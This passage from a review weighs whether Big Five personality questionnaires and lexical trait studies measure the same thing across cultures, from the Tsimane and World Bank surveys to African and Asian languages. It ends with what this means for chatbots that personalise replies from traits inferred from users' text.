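Researchers commonly want at least 0.70. Conscientiousness came close at 0.69, followed by extraversion at 0.63, agreeableness at 0.58, openness at 0.54 and neuroticism at only 0.31. Answers to two of the neuroticism items suggest one reason. On average, people agreed strongly both that they worry (4.43 out of 5) and that they stay calm in tense situations (4.56). Someone can worry about the harvest and still be calm in an emergency, but the BFI scores these answers in opposite directions.

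Gurven and colleagues then looked for the five factors. An exploratory analysis, which derives factors from the data, did not produce them. A confirmatory analysis, which imposes them, had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.72, when researchers usually want 0.90 or more. The most forgiving test was Procrustes rotation, which turns a sample's factors to match a target as closely as possible before calculating the congruence coefficient. Even then, the average congruence with American students was 0.62, well short of the usual 0.90. Answers were also less stable over time. When 34 people answered again about a year later, the average correlation between their old and new scores was 0.43, compared with about 0.65 for Western adults.

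The team tried several ways to recover the Big Five. Dropping the 16 reverse-scored items, such as "is shy" for extraversion, helped most, raising the average congruence to 0.76 and bringing three traits above an alpha of 0.70. Congruence was no higher among people who had been to school (0.58) than among those who had not (0.63), and no higher among Spanish speakers (0.56) than among the rest (0.60). Ratings of 430 people by their spouses matched the American pattern even less well, at 0.56.

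Gurven and colleagues argue that two other factors, prosociality and industriousness, describe the Tsimane better. Prosociality combines extraversion and agreeableness items, such as "outgoing" and "forgiving", with two openness items, "original" and "ingenious". It includes both "talkative" and "reserved", which are opposites in the BFI. Gurven and colleagues think people took "reserved" to mean modest, since the Tsimane value those who speak confidently without boasting. Industriousness includes "perseveres", "thorough", "energetic" and "reliable worker".

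These factors have some support beyond the original answers. Spouses' ratings produced a similar pair, with congruence of 0.89 and 0.91. Prosociality scores correlated at 0.74 over a year, higher than for any Big Five trait, but industriousness scores correlated at only 0.36. The varimax rotation that Gurven and colleagues used keeps factors uncorrelated, so the very low correlation they report between the two factors is not evidence of independence.

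There may not even be two distinct factors. Before rotation, a single factor accounted for 21% of the variation in people's answers about themselves, and the next for only 5%. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* (2018), Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues reanalysed the data with Gurven and von Rueden and found one general factor underlying all five traits, which correlated with one another more strongly than in industrial countries. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret this factor as social effectiveness, but acknowledge that other researchers see it as a tendency to give flattering answers.

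The Tsimane data can't easily settle this. After each interview, the assistant rated how shy the person had seemed. People he rated as shyer scored lower on extraversion (a correlation of −0.58), as one would expect, but also on openness (−0.51), agreeableness (−0.50) and conscientiousness (−0.43). Shy Tsimane may really be less open and less diligent, or people who felt awkward with the assistant may have been reluctant to praise themselves, and he may have rated them as shy because he noticed the awkwardness.

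### The same countries, in surveys and on a website

The Tsimane might be a special case. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) analysed 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers collected most of the answers face to face. Fourteen of the surveys came from a World Bank programme that mainly sampled city dwellers and often used local languages. The others covered groups such as farmers, entrepreneurs and civil servants.

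For comparison, Laajaj and colleagues used answers from 198,356 people in the World Bank's 14 countries who took the BFI on a website that told them about their personality. A sample of 642 American adults provided the target. Most of the analysis uses the same 15 items, three per trait.

Before looking for factors, they corrected every dataset for acquiescence. Suppose someone answers 4, "agree", to both "relaxed during stressful situations" and "gets nervous easily". The correction first flips the second answer from 4 to 2, because that item is reverse-scored. Half the gap between the two, (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, is the person's acquiescence on that trait. The correction then averages this figure over all traits that have both kinds of item, subtracts the average from the person's answers to ordinary items, and adds it to the flipped ones. If the average is also 1, both answers become 3, the neutral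 point.

In the World Bank data, the correction reduced the number of negative correlations between items for the same trait from 17 to one. But the 15-item questionnaire has no reverse-scored items for agreeableness or openness, so the correction for those two traits relies on how people answered about the other three. The correction also can't detect someone who agrees only with flattering statements.

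After the correction, Laajaj and colleagues assigned each item to the factor on which it loaded most strongly. All 15 items matched their intended traits in the American data, but in only two of the 23 surveys that included them. On average, four items per survey were assigned to the wrong trait. On the website, all the items matched in 10 of the 14 countries. Average congruence with the American factors was 0.73 in the surveys and 0.90 on the website. In the Ghanaian survey, all three agreeableness items were assigned to the openness factor. Among Ghanaians on the website, every item matched its intended trait, and congruence was 0.97.

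Some results don't fit the averages. Sri Lankans on the website had a congruence of 0.64, slightly below the 0.71 in the Sri Lankan survey. One of the two surveys with no misplaced items was Bolivian, with a congruence of 0.84. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Tsimane's 0.62, because the World Bank's Bolivian respondents were mostly city dwellers and congruence tends to be higher with fewer items. Still, a system that stored a separate scoring rule for Bolivia would probably have the wrong one for the Tsimane.

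### Conscientiousness and income

In the United States and other rich countries, conscientious people tend to earn more. Laajaj and colleagues looked for the same link in 14 poorer countries, controlling for the other traits and scores on a literacy test. Conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in ten countries, and the estimate was negative in three. Emotional stability was more consistently linked to higher income.

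Laajaj and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire explains why conscientiousness did not predict income well, though they don't rule out that diligence pays less where good jobs are scarce. Each trait had three items in each of 23 surveys, which gave 69 chances for an item to be misplaced. Conscientiousness items were misplaced 28 times, openness items 24, agreeableness 20, extraversion 12 and emotional stability 7. Emotional stability, the trait measured best, did predict income well.

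This explanation doesn't cover openness, which was measured nearly as badly as conscientiousness yet predicted income fairly consistently. Laajaj and colleagues suggest that the openness items may have picked up response habits or other attributes that go with income. That is plausible, and it would mean that a distorted scale can create a link as well as hide one. A developer who found a link between conscientiousness scores and preferred replies in Ghana therefore couldn't assume that the link involved conscientiousness itself.

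### A different structure or a distorted measurement?

Gurven and colleagues speculate that the Tsimane may really differ in how their traits combine. There are few ways to succeed in a Tsimane village. People gain respect by producing food for their families and by being good company and generous allies, and each of these requires a mixture of traits. In a large city, people can choose among many occupations and social circles that reward narrower combinations of traits, so traits may vary more independently.

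If they are right, the Big Five should emerge clearly among city dwellers with specialized jobs. Laajaj and colleagues' results count against this. The World Bank surveys mainly covered cities, and the fit was no better among white-collar workers alone. A lack of specialization may explain the Tsimane results, but it can't explain why the Big Five are blurred in Manila or Accra.

Laajaj and colleagues favor explanations based on measurement. They argue that culture is unlikely to be the main problem because the website data show the Big Five in the same countries. However, the website's visitors differed from the general population of those countries. They were young, they had sought out a personality test, and 81% had been to college, compared with 25% in the World Bank surveys. They could answer only in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. A Chinese visitor who takes an American personality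 test in English for fun may have more in common with American students than with most people in Yunnan, where the World Bank ran its Chinese survey. The website and World Bank data therefore differ in language, schooling, motivation and the presence of an interviewer.

Language can't fully explain the contrast between the survey and the website, because the contrast remains where both used the same language. In Colombia, congruence was 0.72 in the survey and 0.97 on the website.

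Differences in schooling may explain why the Big Five emerge more clearly in some populations than in others, but the evidence is mixed. In Germany, the Big Five emerge clearly among highly educated people and less clearly among the less educated. But when Laajaj and colleagues kept only people with some college education, congruence in the World Bank surveys stayed at 0.73. The Tsimane comparison is weaker evidence because those who had been to school had only about three years of it on average. Across regions, congruence rose with literacy scores, from about 0.5 to about 0.7, but the relationship was no longer significant once Laajaj and colleagues accounted for differences between countries.

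Interviewers also influence answers. They may read a question in a particular tone or nudge a hesitant person towards an option. In Kenya, Laajaj and colleagues assigned interviewers at random and found that differences between interviewers explained 9% of the variation in trait scores. In Colombia it was 3%. To see whether removing the interviewer would help, they randomly assigned 330 Colombian farmers to answer either face to face or on paper. All the measures of quality were better on paper, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the results were still worse than on the website. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

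One assistant interviewed all the Tsimane participants, so differences between interviewers can't have made the factors less distinct. Answering questions in person instead of on a form may have made them less distinct, for example by encouraging people to give answers that made them look good.

The Tsimane showed about as much acquiescence, or agreement with contradictory statements, as Germans with little schooling (average scores of 0.23 and 0.25). Correcting for it left the Tsimane's congruence almost unchanged, at 0.60. Laajaj and colleagues' surveys still fell short after the correction. Neither team could properly test whether respondents wanted to give flattering answers. Gurven and colleagues removed the nine items with very high or very low average answers, which they assumed were the most flattering or embarrassing. The fit did not improve, but this doesn't rule out flattering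 answers, because people can give them to any item.

Laajaj and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains their results, which seems right. Motivation may be one factor, but neither team measured it. People who want to learn about themselves have a reason to think about each question, while a farmer forty questions into a long survey may just want to finish.

### The case for a universal structure

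Psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa have long argued that the Big Five are a human universal. In 2005, McCrae and colleagues asked college students in 50 cultures to rate someone they knew well. The average congruence with the American factors was below 0.90 only in India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria. In 2007, David Schmitt and colleagues reported Big Five Inventory results from 56 countries. Several African samples had low internal consistency, with an average alpha of 0.48 in Ethiopia and Congo, but their factors still closely resembled the American ones.

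This evidence is considerable and covers many more cultures than the Tsimane study. Its weakness is the choice of respondents. Gurven and colleagues point out that six of Schmitt's seven African countries used the English questionnaire and that all five South American samples consisted of college students. The studies show only that the Big Five describe students almost everywhere.

When the five factors don't appear in data from a poor country, defenders of the universal view tend to blame translation or unfamiliar question formats. Gurven and colleagues object that no theory predicts five factors. Researchers found them by analysing data, so they have no independent reason to treat data with a different pattern as faulty. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the Tsimane's two factors, which researchers found by analysing data and explained afterwards.

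In *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) analysed answers to a 120-item questionnaire from 130,602 people in 22 countries and found that country accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's traits. This is encouraging for personalization because it suggests that a user's nationality predicts very little about their personality.

But similar scores aren't necessarily comparable, and Kajonius and Mac Giolla did not test whether loadings or intercepts were equal across countries. They fitted a separate model in each country, and the fit was acceptable on one index (RMSEA) but poor on another (CFI). CFI was below 0.90 for extraversion and openness in all 22 countries, and it was especially low in East Asia, at 0.75 for extraversion in China. All the respondents were online volunteers who answered in English. Even the country averages are uncertain, because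 across the 16 countries that McCrae's team had also studied, they correlated with that team's averages at only 0.32 to 0.54, depending on the trait.

### Nineteen countries and Mongolia

Probability samples are better because respondents don't select themselves. In *A test of a new short Big-Five tool in large probabilistic samples*, Minkov, Van De Vijver and Schachner (2019) gave a 15-item questionnaire to probability samples of more than 1,000 people in each of 19 countries, including Nigeria, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The five factors appeared in all the countries, so the questionnaire seems to have configural invariance.

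Accounts conflict on the next level, metric invariance. In 2019, Minkov and colleagues wrote that the questionnaire lacked it because of some items, and that comparing countries' scores seemed premature. In 2022, a team that again included Minkov and Schachner described the questionnaire's metric invariance as acceptable, but not its scalar invariance. The later team may have applied a more lenient standard, or thought that a few deviant items don't matter much. Either way, the questionnaire doesn't support one cut-off for everyone.

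In *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* (2022), Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could measure the Big Five in a whole population, not just among educated people online. They wrote 34 items and revised them with Mongolian social scientists, avoiding anything hard to translate. For each item, people chose between two opposite statements, such as "I often talk a lot" and "I usually keep quiet", or a middle option. This format leaves little room for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, because nobody can agree with both.

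A polling agency surveyed 1,500 adults who matched the census, including 372 herders. Minkov and colleagues kept the three best items for each trait, and the resulting model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.946. The Big Five structure was no clearer among people who had higher education, lived in cities, earned more or answered online than in the sample as a whole. Loadings were fairly similar across these groups, but the thresholds at which people moved from one answer to the next, which serve as intercepts here, were less similar.

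The study shows that local adaptation can work, and is some of the best evidence that the problem in Laajaj and colleagues' surveys was partly the questionnaire. However, Minkov and colleagues discarded more than half of their items for not fitting the Big Five well enough, then tested the fit of the rest on the same 1,500 people. They reply that overfitting is less of a danger in a large sample, but a large sample only reduces the role of chance, and they had still selected the items to show five factors. Mongolians are also well educated, and about 96% of the respondents had at least a secondary or vocational education, so the study can't show how people with little schooling, like the Tsimane, would answer an adapted questionnaire.

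### Which levels the questionnaires reach

Thalmayer and Saucier noted in 2014 that researchers regularly used Big Five questionnaires across cultures but had generally not run full invariance tests on them. More results are now available, and Sheppard and colleagues collected them in their 2026 review. The table gives the main ones. HEXACO is a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility.

| Questionnaire | Where researchers tested it | Highest level reached |
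|---|---|---|
| BFI, 44 items | 31 countries | Metric, except for neuroticism |
| BFI, 10 items | Several countries | None |
| BFI-2, 15-item short form | France, Germany, Poland, Spain, United States | Scalar |
| NEO-PI-R, 240 items | 23 cultures | Scalar, but only configural for openness |
| IPIP-NEO, 120 items | 12 countries, in English | Scalar for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness; metric for the rest |
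| HEXACO-PI-R | 33 countries and 16 languages | Metric |

Most of the questionnaires reach metric invariance. Scalar invariance is more common than the surveys in poor countries would suggest, but it is found mostly with long questionnaires, among English-speaking respondents or across a handful of Western countries. Openness is the least dependable trait, which is a problem for a chatbot because openness seems an obvious guide to whether a user would enjoy an unusual suggestion.

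Giving everyone the questionnaire in English doesn't guarantee that their answers are comparable either. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes an earlier comparison of Americans and Filipinos, all answering in English, in which almost 40% of the items showed differential item functioning.

The vignettes are a possible remedy. People rate themselves and also rate imaginary characters from short descriptions. If someone calls a mildly sociable character "very extraverted", researchers can infer that this person tends to give high ratings and adjust their self-rating. Sheppard and colleagues report that the method made the BFI's factors clearer in Rwanda and the Philippines. It assumes that people judge the characters by the same standard as themselves, and it lengthens the questionnaire.

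### Which of these samples do chatbot users resemble?

None of these studies selected people for their chatbot use. Chatbot users in poorer countries are like the visitors to Laajaj and colleagues' website in that they are online by choice and usually write their own answers, with no interviewer present. But people who ask a chatbot to draft a letter or explain a crop disease aren't there to learn about their personality. They can also write in many more than four languages, and they don't need a college education. With voice interfaces, even people who can't read can use a chatbot, and most Tsimane adults couldn't read at the time of the study.

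The website's congruence of 0.90 is therefore probably too high for chatbot users in general, especially for chatbots with wider audiences. The surveys' 0.73 may be too low, since interviewers and tired respondents caused some of the distortion. Only the Mongolian data allow a comparison between online respondents and a whole population, and the two hardly differed. That is reassuring about less connected Mongolians, but it also suggests that being online does not by itself make people's answers fit the Big Five better.

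Reliability is also a problem. Laajaj and colleagues mention that tests used for decisions about individuals usually need an alpha of about 0.9. With three items per trait, the average alpha was 0.44 in the surveys, 0.57 on the website and 0.70 in the American sample. If a system labeled each user as above or below average on a trait, the label would be right for about 73% of people in the surveys, 77% on the website and 82% in the American sample, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages assume that scores follow a normal distribution and that alpha is a good estimate of reliability.

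Items for the same trait correlated at 0.45 on average in the American data and 0.22 in the surveys. By the formula for alpha, reaching 0.9 would therefore take 11 questions per trait in the American data and 32 in the surveys, where all five traits would need 160. The extra questions would raise alpha without separating the traits. In the six surveys that used all 44 items, alpha rose to 0.62, but items for the same trait correlated at only 0.17 on average, hardly more than the 0.11 average for items for different traits.

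## Trait words in different languages

Big Five questionnaires all test for five known traits in a new population. A translated questionnaire can show that agreeableness and openness overlap in a Ghanaian survey, but not which other differences between people Ghanaians care about, because it covers only the traits psychologists already had in mind. Minkov and colleagues recovered the Big Five in Mongolia but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a questionnaire built from Mongolian words would have worked better. To find out, researchers have to start from the words people use to describe one another and see which dimensions emerge.

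### From a dictionary to a set of factors

The lexical method derives personality dimensions from the words a language has for describing people. It assumes, as the psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed in 1981, that the more a difference between people matters in their dealings with each other, the more languages will have a word for it. Researchers collect the words in a dictionary that describe psychological differences between people, and cut the list to a few hundred by dropping synonyms and rare words. They then ask people to rate how well each word describes themselves or someone they know, and factor-analyse the ratings. The Big Five came from studies of this kind in English, German and Dutch.

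*Taxonomy and structure of the Romanian personality lexicon* (Burtăverde and De Raad, 2019) is a typical example. Two readers went through a dictionary of 67,000 entries and agreed on 1,746 adjectives. Ten judges sorted these into categories, and 412 were kept as words for lasting dispositions, excluding words for temporary states, looks, and pure praise or blame. Then 515 Romanians rated themselves on the 412 words. Burtăverde and De Raad standardized each person's ratings to the same average and spread (ipsatizing) to remove acquiescence. The five-factor solution was close to the Big Five, but its fifth factor contrasted rebelliousness with conventionality, rather than being the intellect or openness factor found in English. The six-factor solution only partly matched HEXACO because the honesty-humility factor was weak.

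The same people also completed a translated Big Five questionnaire, and its scales correlated most strongly with the matching Romanian factors. But the questionnaire scored them on intellect, and only the Romanian words showed that the nearest local dimension was largely about defying convention.

### Three factors, or two?

Factors from two languages are harder to compare than two translations of a questionnaire, because the word lists differ. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, compared factors from 14 studies in 12 languages. They extracted solutions with one to six factors from each study, which gave 294 factors in all. For each of the 91 pairs of studies, they kept only the words that appeared in both lists and calculated congruence coefficients after Procrustes rotation. On average, solutions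 with three factors replicated across languages, but solutions with more did not.

The shared words may be only a small part of each list. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) discusses an earlier comparison by De Raad's group of six-factor structures from 13 studies. Typically only about 30% of the words in one study had a counterpart in another, and the average congruence was about .75. The procedure leaves out words without a counterpart, which are the most likely to express a local dimension, so it can make languages look more alike than they are.

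Even so, researchers dispute whether three factors replicate. Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues argue in *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages* that no structure in the 91 comparisons reached a truly acceptable congruence, and that none did better than two factors. The threshold may explain part of the disagreement, since some researchers accept an average congruence of .80 and others require .90. In *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, De Raad's group later merged data from 11 studies, with 7,104 people and 1,993 words, and again found three factors, which they called affiliation, dynamism and order. But ten of the 11 languages were European and the other was Filipino, so "pan-cultural" overstates the range of cultures covered.

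Saucier and colleagues studied a more varied set of languages: Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish, Hungarian, Maa and Supyire. They extracted two factors in each language, took the 50 words most closely tied to each factor, and compared the English translations. The 900 words had 680 different translations. Twenty English words appeared in at least five languages, and 17 of those always belonged to the same factor. Ten of the 17, including "honest", "kind" and (in reverse) "selfish", made up a factor called social self-regulation. The other seven, including "active", "brave" and (in reverse) "timid", made up dynamism.

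This is good evidence for a common core. If words fell on the two factors at random, a word found in five languages would have a 1 in 16 chance of falling on the same factor in all five. We would expect about one of the twenty words to do so, but 17 did. However, the study cannot test whether loadings or intercepts are equal, because it compares lists of translations and the languages have no common set of items.

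Two axes also leave out a great deal. Saucier and colleagues compared their factors with standard questionnaires in a sample of 416 Americans. Dynamism correlated with openness, or its nearest equivalent, at .19 to .37, and social self-regulation hardly correlated with it. A two-axis profile would therefore account for roughly 4% to 14% of the variance in openness, even among Americans, the population in which openness is best established.

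### Maa and Supyire

*Personality Structure in East and West Africa* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) analyzes two of the nine languages more fully, in the first published lexical studies from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers interviewed 166 speakers of Maa, the language of the Maasai herders of Kenya and Tanzania, and 115 speakers of Supyire, a language of farmers in southern Mali. Hardly any of the Maasai could read, so interviewers read out about 200 words in each language and used pictures of a bucket filling with water as a rating scale. People in many traditional communities rarely describe their own character, so participants described someone they admired and then someone they admired less.

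To test the imported models, Thalmayer and colleagues built a marker scale for each factor from words in their lists that matched the factor's known content. They then correlated these scales with the factors in the local ratings. They counted a model as replicated if the highest correlations between scales and factors averaged at least .70. At a correlation of .70, a scale and a factor share about half their variance.

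| Model | Average match in Maa | Average match in Supyire |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors (social self-regulation, dynamism) | .74 | .70 |
| Three factors (affiliation, dynamism, order) | .45 | .56 |
| Big Five | .45 | .49 |
| Six factors | .41 | .45 |

Only the two-factor model passed, and it barely passed in Supyire. The Big Five average for Supyire combines four traits whose matches averaged .60 with openness, which had no good match. Thalmayer and colleagues found no words for creativity, introspection or conventionality among the frequent words of either language. They had to add a rarer Maa word for "imaginative" to test openness.

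Thalmayer and colleagues point out that a missing trait word shows only that people seldom talk about the trait, not that they lack it. Africa has rich traditions of music and art, and local advisers suggested that people may regard carving or playing music as skilled work, with no special link to imagination. The paper also mentions a study of Arabic in the Levant that found openness in people's spontaneous descriptions but not in dictionary words. A farmer in Mali may enjoy unusual suggestions from a chatbot as much as anyone, and an openness axis could still be useful to him if the system could find evidence of openness in what he writes.

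Whether a model replicates also depends on the criterion. When Thalmayer and colleagues used Procrustes rotation and accepted an average congruence of .80, the three-factor and six-factor models also replicated in Supyire, but the Big Five did not. At .90, only the two-factor model replicated, and only in Supyire. The samples were small for 200 words, and the word lists were the shortest in any lexical study so far.

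About 98% of the Maasai answers were a plain "yes" or "no", and every admired person was described as "not lazy" and "not a thief". A single factor running from virtue to bad character accounted for 70% of the variance. Asking about one admired and one less admired person encourages such a result, but among Supyire speakers, who did the same task, the first factor accounted for only 26%. Thalmayer and colleagues suggest that the Maasai have a very definite idea of what a good person is like. If so, a system that inferred traits from how Maasai users describe people would mostly measure whether the users approve of those people.

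### How the researcher's choices affect the count

It is less certain how many local dimensions there are than how many imported ones fail. In Maa, one standard test of how many factors to keep gave two and another gave ten. The largest interpretable solution had five factors with two methods of rotation and nine with a third. Thalmayer and colleagues chose five because that solution changed least when they varied the method. One of the five factors rests on only two words and seems to reflect resentment between young people and the elders who hold power. In Supyire they chose ten factors, including one for diligence versus laziness, a contrast the language has many words for.

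The choice of words matters as much as the choice of rotation. Lexical studies have mostly used adjectives, which suits European languages. *Personality in Swahili culture* (2024) drew 3,732 terms from a dictionary and from speakers' own descriptions. Only about 7% of the personality words in the Swahili lexicon are adjectives, so a study limited to adjectives would have excluded nearly all of them.

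Saucier (2022) extends the criticism to English in *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology*. Five factors account for only about a quarter of the variance in ratings of personality words, and he doesn't believe the rest is noise. Varimax, the usual rotation method, rarely yields more than about a dozen meaningful factors, but other methods have produced 30 or more that are fairly stable across methods. These narrower factors should also predict behavior better. The Big Five may therefore partly result from researchers' decision to stop at five factors.

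Broad axes are the most likely to exist everywhere, but they give developers little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a particular person. Narrow axes are more informative, but nobody yet knows which of them carry over between populations. Thalmayer, Mather and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-Cultural Big Two*, have started to turn the two-factor model into a questionnaire, initially in English. AlignX instead uses ninety axes, but even that many may not cover what people elsewhere notice about one another.

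### Inventories that start locally

Some researchers have built whole questionnaires from local descriptions while keeping imported traits where they fit. The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, for example, has four factors. According to Sheppard and colleagues, social potency combines parts of extraversion and openness, dependability combines parts of conscientiousness and emotional stability, and accommodation resembles agreeableness. The fourth factor, interpersonal relatedness, includes saving face.

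In South Africa, researchers could not rely on dictionaries because some of the 11 official languages had no easily accessible ones. *Validating Indigenous Versions of the South African Personality Inventory* reports that they instead asked people in interviews to describe themselves, a parent, a grandparent, friends, and their most and least favourite teachers. Descriptions such as "caring" and "approachable" came up in every language group, while "consistent" came up only in Afrikaans. The final inventory keeps four of the Big Five but replaces agreeableness with two social-relational factors. The positive factor covers helping, guiding and keeping the peace, and the negative factor covers rudeness, fault-finding and acting superior. Sheppard and colleagues report that this structure was equivalent across four South African ethnic groups, so an inventory built from local descriptions doesn't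 have to use different dimensions for every group.

A local trait dimension is worth adding only if it explains something that the imported ones don't. Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2021) tested this in Namibia in *The Khoekhoegowab Personality Inventory*. They made ten short scales, including Gossip, Temper and Prosocial Diligence, from an earlier lexical study of the Khoekhoegowab language. More than 600 adults answered these and a translated questionnaire on six imported traits, along with questions about health, religion and income. After accounting for age, gender and the imported traits, the local scales explained a further 4% to 14% of the differences between people in every outcome except income, where the gain was not significant. These gains are too large to be chance, since ten meaningless scales would have added less than 2% in a sample of this size.

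However, the largest gain, for substance abuse, deserves less weight because the local Temperance scale was built from words for substance abuse and religiousness. The 13% gain for mental health problems overall is more persuasive, although that total also includes substance abuse.

The scale called Humility, which actually measures pride and haughtiness, may overlap considerably with agreeableness. The correlation between them was only −.17, the scale's strongest with any imported trait, but both scales were very unreliable, with alphas of .34 and .37. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the alphas, the standard correction for unreliability, gives about −.48. Thalmayer and colleagues note that the Chinese inventory improved predictions of life, career and health outcomes in Western samples too, so American profiles may have been missing a dimension that researchers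 first noticed in China.

### A user whose main dimension is missing

Suppose a system describes everyone by the Big Five, and one user cares most about being able to take criticism without losing face. If concern for face is unrelated to all five traits, the profile contains no information about it. Two users with identical profiles can then want opposite things, and more evidence about the five traits will not help the system tell them apart.

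If concern for face correlates with agreeableness at, say, 0.5, and both are normally distributed, a system that guessed "cares about face" for every user above average in agreeableness would be right about two in three of them, compared with one in two by chance. But agreeableness would still leave three quarters of the variation in concern for face unexplained.

The missing dimension can also distort the axes that are there. Say that people's answers to every agreeableness item follow

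*x* = 3 + 0.8*A* + 0.4*F* + *ε*

where *A* is agreeableness and *F* is concern for face, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unrelated to each other. Someone with average agreeableness and a very strong concern for face (*F* = 2) has an expected answer of 3.8. So does someone who is one standard deviation more agreeable than average and has an ordinary concern for face. The first person may want frank criticism, tactfully put, and the second may simply enjoy a friendly tone. The system gives both the same label.

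If every agreeableness item picks up concern for face equally, the scale would pass a scalar invariance test, and a group with a stronger concern for face would look more agreeable. The same happens with acquiescence that affects every item equally. If only some items pick up concern for face, the test may flag them, or the model may fit badly in both groups. Either result is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. An analyst who drops the flagged items gets a cleaner measure of agreeableness but removes the only trace of face from the data.

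Invariance tests also cover only the items they include. In 2025, researchers built scales for six traits from single words and found measurement invariance among 1,746 eighteen-year-olds in Kenya, Namibia and South Africa. That result does not show whether a trait outside those six would have mattered more to them.

A developer would have to look outside the existing axes, for example by checking what the profile fails to predict. If users with the same profile keep choosing different replies, and each user's choices are consistent from week to week, the profile is missing some stable preference. Interviews like those in South Africa could then suggest what that preference is, and a comparison like the Namibian one could test whether an axis for it improves predictions enough to be worth adding.

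## Inferring personality from what users write

Few chatbot users will fill in a 44-item questionnaire, let alone a 160-item one, but a developer can have a language model estimate users' traits from the messages they write. In the measurement model, *x* is then the language model's score for a text. As with AlignX, groups may differ in how openly people express a trait and in how well the language model interprets what they write.

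A personalization system estimates a trait from a user's text, then uses that estimate to predict which replies the user will like. This assumes both that text reveals the trait equally well in every group and that the trait goes with the same preferences in every group.

When a model uses personality inferred from messages to predict a preference, the prediction can be weak because the model misjudges personality or because personality is only loosely related to the preference. Suppose that in group A the model's estimates of extraversion correlate at 0.4 with people's real extraversion, which correlates at 0.3 with a taste for chatty replies. If the messages carry no other information about that taste, the estimates correlate with it at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In group B the figure is only 0.04. The model may be judging extraversion less accurately in B (0.13 × 0.3 ≈ 0.04), or extraverts in B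 may care less about chattiness (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). In the first case, the developer needs to improve the model's estimates. In the second, the model should reply differently to people in A and B who have the same score. Telling the two cases apart requires another measure of extraversion, such as a questionnaire.

### From a trait to a preference

*Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) avoids the first assumption by using questionnaire answers instead of text. Its 307,313 volunteers took online personality tests between 1998 and 2019. Their average age was 25, and they came from countries including the United States, India and China. A model receives each person's answers to a 120-item Big Five questionnaire and has to predict their answers to a 300-item version.

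Their method steers the model without retraining it. It gives the model questionnaire statements answered "yes" or "no" and records the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. For each head, a simple classifier learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The method selects the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifts their activity in the classifier's direction whenever the model writes. It then searches for the size of shift that best reproduces the person's answers.

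On 300 test subjects, a steered Llama-3-8B model was off by an average of 0.88 points per item on the five-point scale. GPT-4o did equally well with only the person's answers in its prompt. Always choosing the middle option would be off by 1.2 points if people's answers were spread evenly over the five options, so the improvement is moderate. Two versions of Llama that Zhu and colleagues retrained did worse than this baseline, at about 1.5 points. The longer questionnaire contains the shorter one, so part of the test may repeat answers the method had already used.

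A small experiment with human evaluators is closer to what a chatbot user would experience. The evaluators filled in the questionnaire, and Zhu and colleagues steered a larger Llama model to match each of them. On 300 general prompts, the evaluators preferred the steered replies 38% of the time, preferred the original model's replies 31% of the time, and called the rest ties.

This design assumes that people want an assistant who resembles them. A cautious person may well want cautious advice, but a disorganized person might prefer an organized assistant. Steering the model towards low conscientiousness also slightly reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 73.47% to 72.75%. The system doesn't have to interpret anyone's writing, but it is limited by its questionnaire, which reached scalar invariance across 12 countries for only three of the five traits. Zhu and colleagues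 average their results over all test subjects, which would hide any difference between countries.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) write out the link from trait to preference as rules in *PACIFIC*. Under these rules, people want what resembles them for four of the traits, so open people like novelty and conscientious people like structure. The rule for neuroticism is reversed, because anxious people want safety. An anxious traveller choosing between a 45-minute and a three-hour layover takes the longer one, while a calm traveller takes the shorter one to save time.

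Zhao and colleagues used these rules to label preferences and answer options by trait. They then tested whether a user's preferences on other topics help a model choose the right answer from four options. The first test used PREFEVAL, an existing benchmark of 1,000 synthetic preferences. The second used a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and their own dataset of 1,200 preference statements, with 120 for each end of each trait.

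| Preferences in the prompt | Accuracy on PREFEVAL | Accuracy on the 1,200-statement dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 25.75% |
| From mixed traits | 67.50% | 29.25% |
| From the same trait as the question | 82.50% | 63.00% |
| From the same trait, plus unrelated ones | 72.92% | 61.75% |

Preferences that share the question's trait clearly help, and with them a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 99.25% on the second dataset. But the preferences in both datasets are synthetic, and Zhao and colleagues generated those in the second to express a given trait, so the link between trait and preference is built in. The high scores show that models can follow this link, but not whether real users' preferences do.

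The evidence about real people comes from 15 annotators, including PhD students, engineers and data analysts. They took a Big Five test, saw questions matched to their dominant trait, and preferred the expected answer 91% of the time. This is weak support for the rules because Zhao and colleagues did not show the same questions to people with the opposite trait. Anxious people might prefer a three-hour layover, for example, only because nearly everyone does.

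In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) used eight answers from each of 750 respondents to American opinion surveys and eight film ratings from each of 100 people. A language model explained each answer or rating in terms of the person's Big Five traits, Schwartz values or other beliefs. Adding these explanations to a prompt containing the answers or ratings improved predictions of the person's other choices in nearly all demographic categories.

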